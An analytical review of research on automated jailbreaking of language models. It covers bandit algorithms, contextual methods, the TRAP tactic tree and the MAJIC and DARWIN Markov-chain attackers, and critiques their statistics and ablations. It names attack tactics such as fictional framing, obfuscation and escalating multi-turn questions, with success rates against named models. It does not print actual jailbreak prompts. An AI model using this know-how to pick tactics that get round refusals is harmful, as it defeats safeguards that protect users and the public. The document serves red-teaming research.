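Shukla and colleagues write that bandit algorithms "outperform the best jailbreaks". This needs some care. If a frozen algorithm uses tactic $i$ with probability $p_i$, and tactic $i$ works on a share $\mu_i$ of the test requests, then its expected success rate is

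$$\sum_i p_i\mu_i\le\max_i\mu_i.$$

On any one target, a frozen bandit can at best match the best tactic for that target, because its success rate is a weighted average of the tactics' success rates. For example, if tactics A, B and C have success rates of 10%, 60% and 50%, an attacker who uses them 10%, 60% and 30% of the time succeeds on 52% of requests, compared with 60% for always using B.

The bandit algorithms beat the three tactics with the highest average success rates across all the models. An attacker might choose those tactics from published results, but they sometimes work very badly on a particular model. Against OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, the tactic with the highest overall average worked on 6% of requests, while Thompson sampling found a less obvious tactic and reached 49%.

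Another experiment supports this explanation. Shukla and colleagues removed the tactics with the best overall averages, a few at a time, until only the ten worst were left. The success rate of random choice fell to about 20%, but several of the bandits still reached about 50%, which is only a little better than sending the plain requests. Some tactics that do badly on most models must do well on a few, and the bandits found them.

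### The comparison with brute force

An attacker could get the same kind of information without a bandit by using 9,036 messages to try all 70 tactics on the same 129 requests, then using the most successful tactic on the rest. Shukla and colleagues argue that this is risky because an unlucky order of requests can make a weak tactic look best. Against Llama 3.1 70B, they found an order in which an encoding tactic did best on the first 129 requests but then worked on only 5.1% of the test requests. Thompson sampling, given the same order, reached 67.2%.

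This is a deliberately constructed worst case, and an attacker is very unlikely to meet it by accident. By the inequality above, at least one tactic must work on about 67% of the test requests. In a random sample of 129 similar requests, that tactic would succeed about 87 times and the encoding tactic about 7 times. An attacker can get a random sample by shuffling the requests.

The theoretical argument also doesn't quite fit the example, which uses Thompson sampling. EXP3's guarantee holds for any order of requests, but Thompson sampling's guarantee assumes fixed success rates. And the example's order of requests was designed to work against brute force, not Thompson sampling.

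Shukla and colleagues do not report how brute force does on average over random orders, which is the comparison that would matter to an attacker. With 129 tries, the standard error of a tactic's success rate is at most 4.4 percentage points, so brute force would probably find a tactic close to the best. Bandits should have a clearer advantage when the attacker can send fewer messages, and they also succeed more often while they learn.

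### A smaller test with ten styles

Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) compared a bandit with random choice more directly in *Red-Bandit*. They trained a separate version of the attacker model for each of ten attack styles, such as role-play, slang and historical scenarios, and chose among the styles with two simple algorithms. Epsilon-greedy uses the style with the best record 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each style's average, larger for styles with fewer tries, and picks the style with the highest total.

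The table gives success rates in percent against Llama 3.1 8B, with one message per request and the epsilon-greedy algorithm.

| Attacker model | Random style | Bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.5 | 50.9 |
| Trained for each style | 55.8 | 58.7 |

On the 104 test requests, the bandit gained 13 successes with the untrained attacker and 3 with the trained ones. The gain of 3 could easily be chance. Training may have improved the weaker styles, leaving less to gain from choosing between them. But the experiment used only one target and measured success by looking for refusal phrases, which is unreliable.

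Ziakas and colleagues also suggest that the styles the bandit settles on should reveal a model's weaknesses, but their own figures give some reason for doubt, because different algorithms sometimes preferred different styles on the same model. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, epsilon-greedy used uncommon dialects 71% of the time, while UCB used historical scenarios most, at 35%. On GPT-4o, epsilon-greedy preferred slang and UCB again preferred historical scenarios. Both preferred hypotheticals on Llama 3.1 8B. Where they disagree, at least one algorithm may be reflecting early luck, or several styles may work about equally well.

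### Methods that look at the request

The best tactic may depend on the request. For example, a technical disguise might suit a question about software better than one about fraud. Contextual bandits try to predict which tactic will succeed from a numerical summary of the request's text, so they can in principle do better than using the best single tactic for every request.

In Shukla and colleagues' experiments, methods that used a summary of the request to choose a tactic did worse than Thompson sampling. LinUCB came closest, at 69.7%, and LinearCB did about as well as random choice. Shukla and colleagues say the reason is not entirely clear, but they suspect an interaction between the summaries and the prediction method. They summarised the disguised request, using only 10 to 32 numbers. Many disguises are much longer than the request inside them, so the summary may mostly describe the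 tactic rather than the request.

A contextual method did much better in a different setting. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, started from 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 short descriptions of tactics. In each of 10,000 trials, their method works like this:

1. It draws 500 random pairs of a request and a tactic.
2. A small neural network estimates how likely each pair is to succeed and how uncertain that estimate is. The uncertainty is larger for pairs unlike those it has seen.
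3. As in Thompson sampling, the method draws a random score for each pair from these estimates and picks the pair with the highest score.
4. The attacker model writes a prompt from the chosen pair, and the network learns from the judge's verdict on the target's reply.

A version tuned to favour exploitation succeeded in 45% of trials against Llama 3 70B, compared with 9% for random pairs. Against Mistral 7B, it succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 25%.

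With more tactics than trials, most tactics would get one trial or none, so counting each tactic's successes would be useless and the method has to generalise from similar tactics. Shukla and colleagues had 129 trials per tactic, enough for simple counting to work well. This difference in trials per tactic may explain much of the gap between the two results.

But Zymet and colleagues' method also chooses which request to send, so it can raise its success rate by picking easier requests, and it seems to have done so. Against Mistral 7B, its 5,673 successes came from only 2,613 different requests, while random pairing got 2,521 successes from 2,408 different requests. The tactics it chose were almost as varied as randomly chosen ones, with about 480 different tactics in every 500 successes. Zymet and colleagues infer that the targets are guarded against particular kinds of request but not necessarily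 against particular kinds of tactic.

Zymet and colleagues removed this advantage in a second test by fixing each request and letting the trained network choose only the tactic. It had up to 150 attempts per request on HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The method succeeded on every request against Mistral 7B and on 93.4% against Llama 3 70B. The best competing method, AutoDAN-Turbo, had reached 97.6% and 67.2%. However, they took the competitors' figures from an earlier paper and did not test random tactics with the same 150 attempts. Random pairs had worked in 9% of trials against Llama 3 70B, which would mean about 13 successes in 150 attempts on an average request. Random choice might therefore have done very well too, except on the hardest requests.

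### Sharing credit between related tactics

TRAP, the method with the elaborate hand-built reward, generalises between tactics by using a tree. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh sorted 164 tactics into 11 families, such as social engineering and obfuscation, with up to three further levels below. TRAP starts at the root and chooses a branch at each level until it reaches a tactic.

Each branching point has its own gradient bandit. This algorithm stores a preference $H(a)$ for each branch $a$ and chooses branches with probability

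$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{H(a)}}{\sum_b e^{H(b)}}.$$

TRAP also picks a random branch 10% of the time. After an attempt, it compares the reward $R$ with a running average $b$ and updates the branch it took, $a$, and each alternative, $a'$:

$$H(a)\leftarrow H(a)+0.1\,(R-b)\,(1-\pi(a)),\qquad H(a')\leftarrow H(a')-0.1\,(R-b)\,\pi(a').$$

The final choice of tactic gets the full reward, and each level above gets 85% of what the level below it gets, so on a four-step path the choice of family gets 61% of the full reward. The preferences carry over from one request to the next.

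Suppose tactics A and B belong to one family and C is alone in another. With equal preferences, and leaving aside the random choices, TRAP chooses A and B 25% of the time each and C 50% of the time. If A then succeeds, with a reward of 1 and an average of 0 at both levels, the chance of choosing A rises to 27.4%, while B falls to 24.8% and C to 47.9%. B loses less than C because B's family gets credit for A's success. If the family had ten tactics instead of two, B's chance would have risen.

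The tree also affects the choice before TRAP has learned anything. All 11 families are equally likely to be chosen at first, but one has 35 tactics and another has 2. A tactic in the smaller family is therefore about 17 times as likely to be tried early as an average tactic in the larger one. This is a side effect of how Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh grouped the tactics, not evidence that the tactics in small families are better.

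With at most ten messages per request, TRAP succeeded on 46% to 98% of 520 requests against six of its seven targets. The best of four other methods, including PAIR and TAP, reached 7% to 42% on those targets. However, the methods had unequal message budgets, TRAP also drew on a stock of successful past prompts, and the ranking changes under some other judges. On the seventh target, GPT-OSS-120B, TRAP and the other methods all failed completely. Shukla and colleagues report large gains from bandits on the same model, so the requests, tactics or judges must differ a lot between the two studies.

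To find out whether the tree helps, Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh compared it with a flat version that chooses directly among the same tactics. They used 36 of the 164 tactics and 52 requests. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of successes:

| Target | Tree | Flat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49 | 48 | +1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38 | 37 | +1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 48 | 44 | +4 |
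| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51 | 50 | +1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21 | 20 | +1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40 | 42 | −2 |

In total, the tree succeeded on 247 of 312 attempts and the flat version on 241. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh take this as evidence for the hierarchy, but differences of one or two requests are well within the variation between runs. When they ran the full method three times on 30 requests against GPT-4o mini, it succeeded on 13, 13 and 16 of them. Even the four-request gap on Qwen3 could be due to chance.

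The test may also have been too easy for the tree to matter. Sharing credit should help most when there are many tactics and few tries of each, so a comparison using all 164 tactics would have been more informative. The full tree had 11 more successes than the 36-tactic one on GPT-4o mini and differed by at most 3 on the other targets, which suggests that having more tactics can matter more than how the attacker organises them.

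None of TRAP's variants chose tactics at random, so it is unclear how much the learning contributes. With ten tries per request, random choice could be a strong baseline, as it probably was for Zymet and colleagues.

As in the other studies, the best tactic in TRAP's results depended on the target. The obfuscation family ranked first of eight on DeepSeek V3.2 and last on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A family that disguises requests as work in a specialist domain ranked first on Mistral 7B and Qwen3, but sixth or tied for sixth on Llama 4 Scout and Gemini. TRAP was already favouring some families over others during these runs, so families that did poorly early on by chance may be ranked too low.

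## Choosing the next tactic after one has failed

The bandit algorithms above keep one record per tactic and don't take into account which tactic the attacker tried last. But attackers often retry a refused request, and the best next tactic may depend on which one just failed. MAJIC, the Markov chain method mentioned earlier, keeps a separate set of probabilities for choosing the next tactic after each failed one.

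### Why order can matter

An attacker learns something about a request when a tactic fails on it. Suppose tactic A works on 50 of 100 requests, B on 45 and C on 30, and that A also works on 40 of B's requests but only 5 of C's. Once A has failed, B works on 5 of the remaining 50 requests and C works on 25, so C is the better choice even though B is better overall. A bandit algorithm that keeps a single success rate for each tactic would choose B.

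This kind of gain requires tactics that succeed on different requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that even variants of one attack can differ in this way, so together they may cover more requests than the best variant alone. If the attacker has enough messages to try A, B and C, every order succeeds on the same requests, and a good order only saves messages. If the attacker has enough messages for only two, A then C succeeds on 75 requests and A then B on 55.

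Order can matter even with an unlimited budget if the attacker applies the second tactic on top of the first. For example, putting a request in a story and then encoding the whole story produces a different message from encoding the request and then putting it in a story. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested all 132 ordered pairs of 12 simple tactics on 520 requests and three older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model). It counted a pair as successful if both tactics were still recognisable in the final message and the pair had a higher success rate than either tactic alone. Only 5% to 14% of the pairs met both conditions, depending on the model, and no pair beat both of its tactics on all three models.

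Some tactics also interfered with each other. When the attacker started with character-level obfuscation, the second rewrite usually removed one of the two disguises. Fictional framing was by far the strongest single tactic, with success rates of 47% to 70%. Adding it after a weaker tactic often worked better than the weaker tactic alone, but still worse than fictional framing alone. Using fictional framing first and the weaker tactic second was generally even less successful.

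These results are discouraging for an attacker who stacks tactics blindly, but they don't show whether adding a second tactic helps after the first has failed. Bugnot and colleagues sent only the final, doubly disguised message, without checking whether the first tactic had already worked on that request. A pair with a low average could still succeed on some of the requests on which its first tactic fails. The count of successful pairs is also rough, because it includes pairs with any improvement, however small, and each pair's success rate covers only the requests on which both disguises survived.

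Order can also matter within a single conversation, where the target sees the earlier messages. In *SoK*, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) asked a series of related questions before making a harmful request. They graded the questions by how malicious they were, then compared sequences that rose in malice, stayed mild throughout, or followed a random order. The table gives success rates in percent for four of their seven targets.

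| Target | Rising | Mild throughout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96 | 96 | 24 |
| Llama 3 | 82 | 46 | 48 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72 | 48 | 66 |
| Qwen2 | 100 | 96 | 94 |

Li and colleagues varied the order of questions, not of tactics, so their results are only indirect evidence for methods like MAJIC. Question order made a very large difference on Vicuna and hardly any on Qwen2. On Gemma, rising and random order differed by six points. The success rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 requests per model, so that gap would be only three requests.

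An attacker whose tactic has failed may only need to reword it. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compared two ways of writing multi-turn attacks over repeated runs. One used the same general approach every time and relied on random variation in the wording, while the other used a new strategy from a prepared list in each run. The fixed approach reached a high success rate within a few runs, and the varied one improved more gradually. This doesn't isolate the effect of switching, because the fixed approach may have been better than most of the strategies on the list.

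### A Markov chain over tactics

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. If $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, then

$$P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,s_{t-1},\ldots,s_1)=P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t).$$

In MAJIC, the state is the tactic that the attacker has just tried. A transition matrix $M$ holds the probabilities, with $M(i,j)$ being the probability of trying tactic $j$ after tactic $i$ has failed. Each row adds up to 1. For three tactics, it might look like this:

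| Tactic that failed | Next: A | Next: B | Next: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

After A fails, the attacker tries B half of the time. If B also fails, the attacker tries C 60% of the time. If A and B both fail, the probability of going from A to B to C is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The diagonal entries are the probabilities that the attacker repeats the same tactic with new wording.

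Unlike a bandit, the matrix can make the next choice depend on the last tactic. For example, C is the most likely choice after B but the least likely after C itself. If all three rows were the same, the last tactic would make no difference, and the method would choose tactics much as a bandit does.

### MAJIC step by step

Qi and colleagues gave MAJIC five tactics: hypothetical or historical framing, obfuscation, role-play, literary disguise, and one that asks for the opposite of the harmful request and then reverses the answer. The matrix starts from results on a proxy model. An attack on one request then works like this:

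1. MAJIC draws a first tactic at random, favouring those that did well on the proxy model.
2. The attacker model, Mistral 7B, disguises the request with that tactic, and MAJIC sends the result to the target.
3. A judge, GPT-4o, decides whether the reply fulfils the harmful request. If it does, the attack stops.
4. After a failure, MAJIC draws the next tactic from the failed tactic's row of the matrix. The attacker model combines it with the existing disguise, and MAJIC sends the new message.
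5. Once the judge has assessed the new reply, MAJIC updates the entry for the step it has just taken, and repeats from step 4 if the attempt failed.

Suppose MAJIC draws A first and the target refuses. MAJIC then draws B from row A of $M$ and sends a message that combines A and B. If the target refuses again, MAJIC changes $M(A,B)$ and draws from row B. If it draws C and succeeds, it changes $M(B,C)$ and stops.

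The judge's verdict on the first message doesn't change any entry in the matrix, because each entry describes a step from one tactic to another and the first message has no tactic before it. Only the starting probabilities affect the first choice.

### The update rule

When the attacker has gone from tactic $i$ to tactic $j$, MAJIC updates the entry for that step:

$$M(i,j)\leftarrow M(i,j)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_k M(j,k)-M(i,j)\right].$$

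Here $r$ is the reward for the attempt with $j$, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves. The discount factor $\gamma$ weights $\max_k M(j,k)$, the largest entry in row $j$.

The rule comes from Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-term value of each action. An action is valuable if it brings an immediate reward or leads to a state where later actions are likely to bring one. A tactic that fails may therefore still be worthwhile if it sets up another that often works.

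In the matrix above, $M(A,B)=0.5$ and the largest entry in row B is 0.6. Take $\alpha=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$. If B fails, the reward is 0 and the new entry is

$$0.5+0.5\,[0+0.9\times0.6-0.5]=0.52.$$

The attacker has just seen B fail after A, yet MAJIC is now more likely to try B after A. This happens whenever $\gamma\max_k M(j,k)$ is larger than $M(i,j)$. If B succeeds, the reward is 1 and the new entry is

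$$0.5+0.5\,[1+0.9\times0.6-0.5]=1.02,$$

which cannot be a probability. Dividing every entry in row A by the row's new total fixes this. After the success, the probability of trying B next is 1.02/1.52, or 67%. After the failure, it is 0.52/1.02, or 51%.

The published description of MAJIC does not mention this rescaling. Its successor, *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses the same rule but rescales the row after each update. DARWIN draws on a growing pool of tactics, which had reached 200 by the main tests. It sets the reward to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and uses $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$.

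With these settings, a success changes DARWIN's probabilities much more than a failure does. Each of the 200 tactics starts with a probability of 0.5% in every row. One failure lowers this to 0.475%, while one success raises it to about 9.5%. DARWIN can therefore quickly exploit a step that happens to succeed, but it needs many failures to rule out a bad one.

MAJIC also lowers the learning rate $\alpha$ as the attack goes on, by repeatedly multiplying it by a constant $\eta$ between 0 and 1, so early results change the matrix more than later ones. With a starting rate of 0.5 and $\eta=0.9$, the rate would fall to 0.17 after ten reductions and to 0.003 after fifty.

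The other mechanism is a periodic partial reset, which moves every entry towards equal probabilities:

$$M(i,j)\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,M(i,j)+\frac{\beta}{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of tactics and $\beta$ sets the strength of the reset. With three tactics and $\beta=0.1$, an entry of 0.8 becomes 0.75 and an entry of 0.1 becomes 0.12. This keeps MAJIC trying tactics that did badly early on, which is useful if the early failures were bad luck or the provider has changed its defences.

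The two mechanisms work against each other in a long attack. Once the learning rate is close to zero, new results barely change the matrix, but each reset still removes a share $\beta$ of the learned preferences. Ten resets with $\beta=0.1$ would shrink every preference to about a third of its size. Unless something restores the learning rate, MAJIC would eventually go back to choosing at random. The published paper gives no values for $\eta$, $\beta$ or the time between resets, so it's hard to say whether this affected the experiments. DARWIN's settings list a single learning rate and no resets.

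### Probabilities in place of values

Q-learning normally keeps its value estimates separate from the probabilities of choosing each action. MAJIC uses one set of numbers for both, which causes several problems.

The probabilities in a row have to add up to 1, but values do not. If B and C both work 90% of the time after A, both should have a high value, but their probabilities cannot both be above 50%. When B succeeds, rescaling lowers C's probability, even though the attacker has learned nothing about C.

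A more serious problem is that the largest entry in a row is a poor measure of how good the attacker's options are. Suppose that after B fails, only C works, and it works 5% of the time. Row B could still put 90% of its probability on C. Now suppose that after C fails, each of the three tactics works 60% of the time. Row C would then stay close to a third for each. The rule would rate the options after B higher, because 0.9 is larger than 0.33, even though the attacker's next attempt is far more likely to succeed after C fails.

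The rule also adds the value of future steps after a success, even though no steps follow. Standard Q-learning omits that term when an attempt ends the task. Without it, the entry after a success in the worked example would be 0.75 instead of 1.02. Rows would still need rescaling, but no single entry could rise above 1.

The rule may still work in practice. A success raises the entry for the successful step by far more than a failure can, so steps that often succeed should end up with the largest entries in their rows. But the rule lacks Q-learning's theoretical support. The usual proof that Q-learning finds the right values also requires the learning rates to add up to infinity, whereas MAJIC's would add up to $\alpha/(1-\eta)$, or 5 with the numbers above.

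### What the last tactic leaves out

After tactic B fails, MAJIC draws the next tactic from the same row of probabilities whether it tried A or C before B. If A and B have both failed, that row might still make A the most likely next choice, while an attacker who remembered both failures might prefer C.

The loss is larger when each tactic is added to the message the previous one produced. After A then B, the message carries both disguises, and adding C to it may have a very different effect from adding C to B alone. Bugnot and colleagues found that an early tactic can ruin a later one. The entry $M(B,C)$ misses these effects because it averages over all messages whose last tactic was B, regardless of what came before.

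A chain could base each choice on the last two tactics instead of one, but with five tactics, the matrix would grow from 25 entries to 125. With DARWIN's 200, it would grow from 40,000 to 8 million, far more than an attacker could learn from a few thousand messages. DARWIN limits the problem by stacking at most three tactics and then starting again from the original request. A budget of 60 messages allows 20 of these attempts.

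The matrix also does not account for the request or the type of failure. In DARWIN, a flat refusal and a nearly complete answer both give a reward of 0, so they have the same effect on the matrix. DARWIN analyses the reasons for a refusal, but it uses the analysis to rewrite the prompt, not to update the matrix.

### Does learning the order help?

Qi and colleagues compared MAJIC with two simpler versions that used the same five tactics. One applied them in a fixed sequence, and the other chose the next tactic at random after each failure. The table gives the results on GPT-4o for the 400 requests in HarmBench.

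| Order of tactics | Success rate (%) | Harmfulness score | Average query count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.2 | 0.25 | 33.4 |
| Fixed | 68.5 | 0.26 | 31.6 |
| Learned (MAJIC) | 95.7 | 0.55 | 13.1 |

The fixed order succeeded on 13 more requests than the random one, which could be due to chance. It was one of 120 possible orders of the five tactics, and another might have done better or worse. The gap between MAJIC and each of these versions is much too large to be due to chance.

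The August 2025 version of the paper also tests the updates and the starting matrix separately. Without updates, MAJIC succeeded on 76.5% of requests. With updates but an even starting matrix, it succeeded on 70.3%. The updates added about 19 points when the starting matrix was good, but with an even starting matrix, MAJIC with updates beat random order by only 5 points. One possible reason is that the update rule learns mainly from successes, and a good starting matrix produces more of them. The version published in March 2026 omits this comparison.

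It is less clear that MAJIC's advantage comes from order. Neither of the simpler versions learns anything, so the comparison doesn't show whether MAJIC benefits from learning which tactics work in general or which work best after a particular tactic. Most of its advantage could have come from using its two or three best tactics more often, regardless of which tactic came before. Timm and colleagues saw this kind of gain when they compared combinations of tactics chosen by experts with random ones. The experts concentrated on a small set of effective tactics, while random search included many that added nothing or made the attack worse.

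Comparing MAJIC with a bandit that has the same five tactics, starting information and budget would settle this. So would comparing it with a version of MAJIC whose rows are identical. Qi and colleagues report neither comparison.

The size of the gain is also somewhat puzzling. If the random version had 40 messages per request, like MAJIC's main runs, it would have used each tactic about eight times and tried about 80% of the 25 possible steps from one tactic to the next at least once. So it should rarely have failed just because it missed a good tactic or pair. Perhaps successful pairs needed several attempts with different wording, or perhaps random stacking produced messages too garbled to work. If the messages were too garbled, some of MAJIC's advantage would come from avoiding the combinations that garble them, and starting each attempt afresh might help the random version a lot.

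### Newer targets and a successor

In July 2026 the same group, Qi and colleagues, retested MAJIC as a baseline for DARWIN, using newer targets and a higher budget of 60 messages per request. They also tested DARWIN without Markov selection to measure how much that component contributed. The table shows HarmBench success rates in percent, with average query counts in brackets.

| Target | MAJIC | DARWIN without Markov selection | DARWIN |
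|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.2 (18.9) | 94.0 (13.2) | 99.7 (2.4) |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.5 (34.2) | 84.5 (39.0) | 93.7 (18.4) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7 (30.6) | 85.0 (34.2) | 93.0 (15.9) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.7 (55.9) | 65.0 (49.2) | 78.2 (28.2) |

MAJIC did worse against GPT-5.5 than it had against GPT-4o, despite the larger budget. Some of the difference may come from the judge. The 2025 tests used a classifier trained for HarmBench, while the 2026 tests used GPT-4o with a five-point scale and counted only the top score as success. Rescoring the same replies with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same five-point scale changed MAJIC's results on these four targets by about a point at most.

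The 2026 results for the other baselines may be less reliable. TAP's success rate and harmfulness score against GPT-5.5 (35.5% and 0.11) are identical to those the 2025 paper reports for GPT-4o. Its results against Claude Sonnet 4.6 match the earlier ones for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and AutoDAN-Turbo's results against Gemini 3.5 Flash match those for Gemini 2.0 Flash. So many exact matches are very unlikely to be chance, because the 2026 tests used new targets, a new judge and a new budget. They may be a copying error, in which case MAJIC's lead over these baselines on the newer models is uncertain. MAJIC's own results don't have such matches.

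Even without Markov selection, DARWIN outperformed MAJIC by 5 to 34 points on every target. Having more and better tactics, and revising them after failures, seems to matter more than choosing their order well.

Markov selection still made a sizeable difference within DARWIN. Against GPT-5.5, the full version succeeded on 37 more of the 400 requests than the version without it, and used less than half as many messages. Removing Markov selection reduced success less than removing any of DARWIN's three other main components did on all three of the harder targets, but it led to the highest query count. This is roughly what we would expect if a good order mostly helps the attacker find a working tactic sooner.

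The transition matrix probably doesn't explain all of this. Its 40,000 entries all start equal, and DARWIN sent about 960 messages over 400 requests against DeepSeek V4 Pro. At least 400 of those were opening messages, whose tactics don't come from the matrix, so DARWIN drew from it at most about 560 times. Yet removing Markov selection raised the average query count from 2.4 to 13.2. So few draws could have trained the matrix well enough to account for that difference only if most attempts started from the same few tactics.

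DARWIN chooses its opening tactic from past results, but Qi and colleagues do not say whether the version without Markov selection also did this. If it did not, worse opening tactics could explain much of the gap between the two versions. The versions may also have had different tactics to choose from, because each developed its own pool from the same 50 starting tactics.

The query counts without Markov selection are also surprisingly high. If every message had the same chance of success, a method that succeeded on 84.5% of requests within 60 messages would use about 28 messages on average. If some requests were easier than others, the average would be lower, because attacks on the easy ones would succeed early. The reported average against GPT-5.5 is 39.0, so each message's chance of success must have risen as the attacks went on. Revising the prompts after each failure might have caused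 this, but choosing tactics at random would not have done so alone.

No other research group appears to have replicated MAJIC's results or DARWIN's. Bugnot and colleagues independently tested ordered pairs, but without using learning. They found that pairs that helped on one model often failed on another. If that also holds for newer models, an attacker would need to learn a separate order for each target.

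## Starting from results on a proxy model

MAJIC and the bandit algorithms choose tactics better as they receive more replies from the target, but they have no replies to guide their first choices. Those choices can instead be based on results from a proxy model, which is a model the attacker runs or can query freely. The attacker tries each tactic on the proxy with a private set of harmful requests (the local data), then uses the most successful tactic first on the target.

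Suppose tactics A and B each work on 10% of requests and C works on 60%, all independently. An attacker who tries C first sends an average of 1.76 messages per request, compared with 2.71 for an attacker who tries C last. Both succeed on 68% of requests if they can send three messages. If they can send only one, perhaps because the provider suspends suspicious accounts quickly, the first attacker succeeds on 60% and the second on 10%.

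### How MAJIC fills its starting matrix

Qi and colleagues set MAJIC's starting probabilities like this:

1. They take 50 varied harmful requests from the StrongREJECT dataset.
2. The attacker model disguises every request with each of the five tactics and sends the 250 results to the proxy, Llama 3 8B. The judge marks each reply as a success or a failure.
3. After each failure, the attacker model rewrites the failed message with a second tactic and tries again.
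4. For each pair of tactics, they calculate how often the second worked after the first had failed:

$$A(i,j)=\frac{\text{successes with } j \text{ after } i \text{ failed}}{\text{failures of } i}.$$

The whole procedure takes at most 1,500 messages to the proxy and none to the target. The success rates from step 2, divided by their total, become the probabilities for the opening tactic. The rates from step 4 go through a softmax, which turns each row into probabilities that add up to 1:

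$$M(i,j)=\frac{e^{A(i,j)/T}}{\sum_k e^{A(i,k)/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly MAJIC favours the tactics that did well on the proxy. Suppose that after one tactic has failed, tactics A, B and C work on the proxy 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The last column below gives the next message's chance of success if the target behaves exactly like the proxy.

| Temperature | A | B | C | Chance of success |
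|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 46% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 35% |
| Equal probabilities | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 33% |

At a temperature of 1, the attacker uses almost none of what it learned from the proxy. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so the tactic with the highest rate is at most $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely to be chosen next as the one with the lowest. The published paper does not give the temperature, but it was presumably well below 1, since the starting matrix made a large difference in the experiments.

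A low temperature has its own cost, because the rates come from small samples. If a tactic failed 30 times on the proxy and the true success rate of the follow-up is 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{30}}\approx0.09,$$

or 9 percentage points. At a temperature of 0.1, an error of that size makes one follow-up about 2.5 times as likely as another that is equally good. At a temperature of 1, it makes it only 1.1 times as likely.

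The best opening tactics also have the least reliable rows. A tactic that works on 40 of the 50 requests leaves only 10 failures from which to estimate its row, and the standard error can then reach 16 percentage points. MAJIC opens most often with tactics that did well on the proxy, so it relies most on the rows with the least data. The softmax doesn't adjust for sample size, so two successes in two attempts count the same as 30 in 30.

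### What the starting matrix adds

In the earlier comparison on GPT-4o and HarmBench's 400 requests, the starting matrix also improved the harmfulness score and the average query count.

| Version | Success rate (%) | Harmfulness score | Average query count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal starting probabilities, with updates | 70.3 | 0.32 | 26.5 |
| Proxy matrix, without updates | 76.5 | 0.39 | 20.2 |
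| Proxy matrix, with updates | 95.7 | 0.55 | 13.1 |

Against a much more capable model from another company, fixed probabilities from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised the success rate 11 points above the 65.2% achieved with random order. The local data came from a different dataset than the test requests, so the gain doesn't depend on having seen those requests beforehand.

The starting matrix mattered surprisingly much, given that MAJIC could update it. The version with equal starting probabilities sent GPT-4o about 10,600 messages over the 400 requests, at least seven times as many as the proxy trials took. If it had kept its matrix between requests, it should have had time to catch up, yet it finished 25 points behind. MAJIC may return to the starting matrix for each new request, in which case 40 messages are too few to learn 25 probabilities. Alternatively, the falling learning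 rate may have stopped the updates from having much effect before MAJIC had learned enough.

DARWIN does not use a proxy model and starts its matrix with equal probabilities. The size of the matrix may be one reason, since MAJIC's procedure could take two million messages with 200 tactics and 50 requests. Qi and colleagues keep the matrix across requests and reset it whenever the target or the dataset changes.

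### Tests of transfer between models

Shukla and colleagues tested proxies more directly by running EXP3's exploration phase on one model, freezing the resulting preferences, and using them to choose tactics for a different model. The table gives results for one target, Google's Gemma 3 27B.

| Model used for exploration | Success rate on Gemma 3 27B (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B itself | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88 |
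| Gemma 3 12B | 87 |
| Gemma 3 4B | about 82 |

An attacker targeting Gemma loses very little by practising on a smaller Gemma model or on a Llama model. The Llama result suggests that belonging to the same family is not the main reason tactics transfer. Sixteen of the 70 tactics had average success rates of at least 60% across the 15 models, so an attacker could find a widely effective tactic by practising on almost any proxy. The attacker might do about as well on Gemma by skipping the proxy and using the tactics with the best published averages.

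A proxy would be more useful for a target with unusual weaknesses, but only if the proxy shared them. For example, the tactic with the best overall average rarely worked on GPT-OSS-20B, so an attacker who practised on a model where that tactic did best would choose a poor tactic for GPT-OSS-20B.

Transfer to a hosted model looked much weaker. With preferences learned on Llama 3.1 8B, EXP3 succeeded on 21% of requests against xAI's Grok. Without a figure for random tactics on Grok, it's hard to say whether the proxy helped. The success rate also varied considerably with the model's settings and the time of day. Attackers also can't learn which tactics the provider's filters catch by testing an open model on their own computer.

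The local data does not seem to need to cover the kind of harm the attacker cares about. Leaving the test domain out of the exploration requests changed the average success rates by about 6 points at most. Thompson sampling's success rate in that test ranged from 81.8% on healthcare to 87.6% on finance.

### Why rankings change more than success rates

TRAP's results are less favourable for transfer. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh ranked the eight tactic families that TRAP used most often by how well they worked on each target, with 1 as the best.

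| Family | Llama 4 Scout | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 235B | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational tactics | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Specialist-domain disguise | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Format and structure | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
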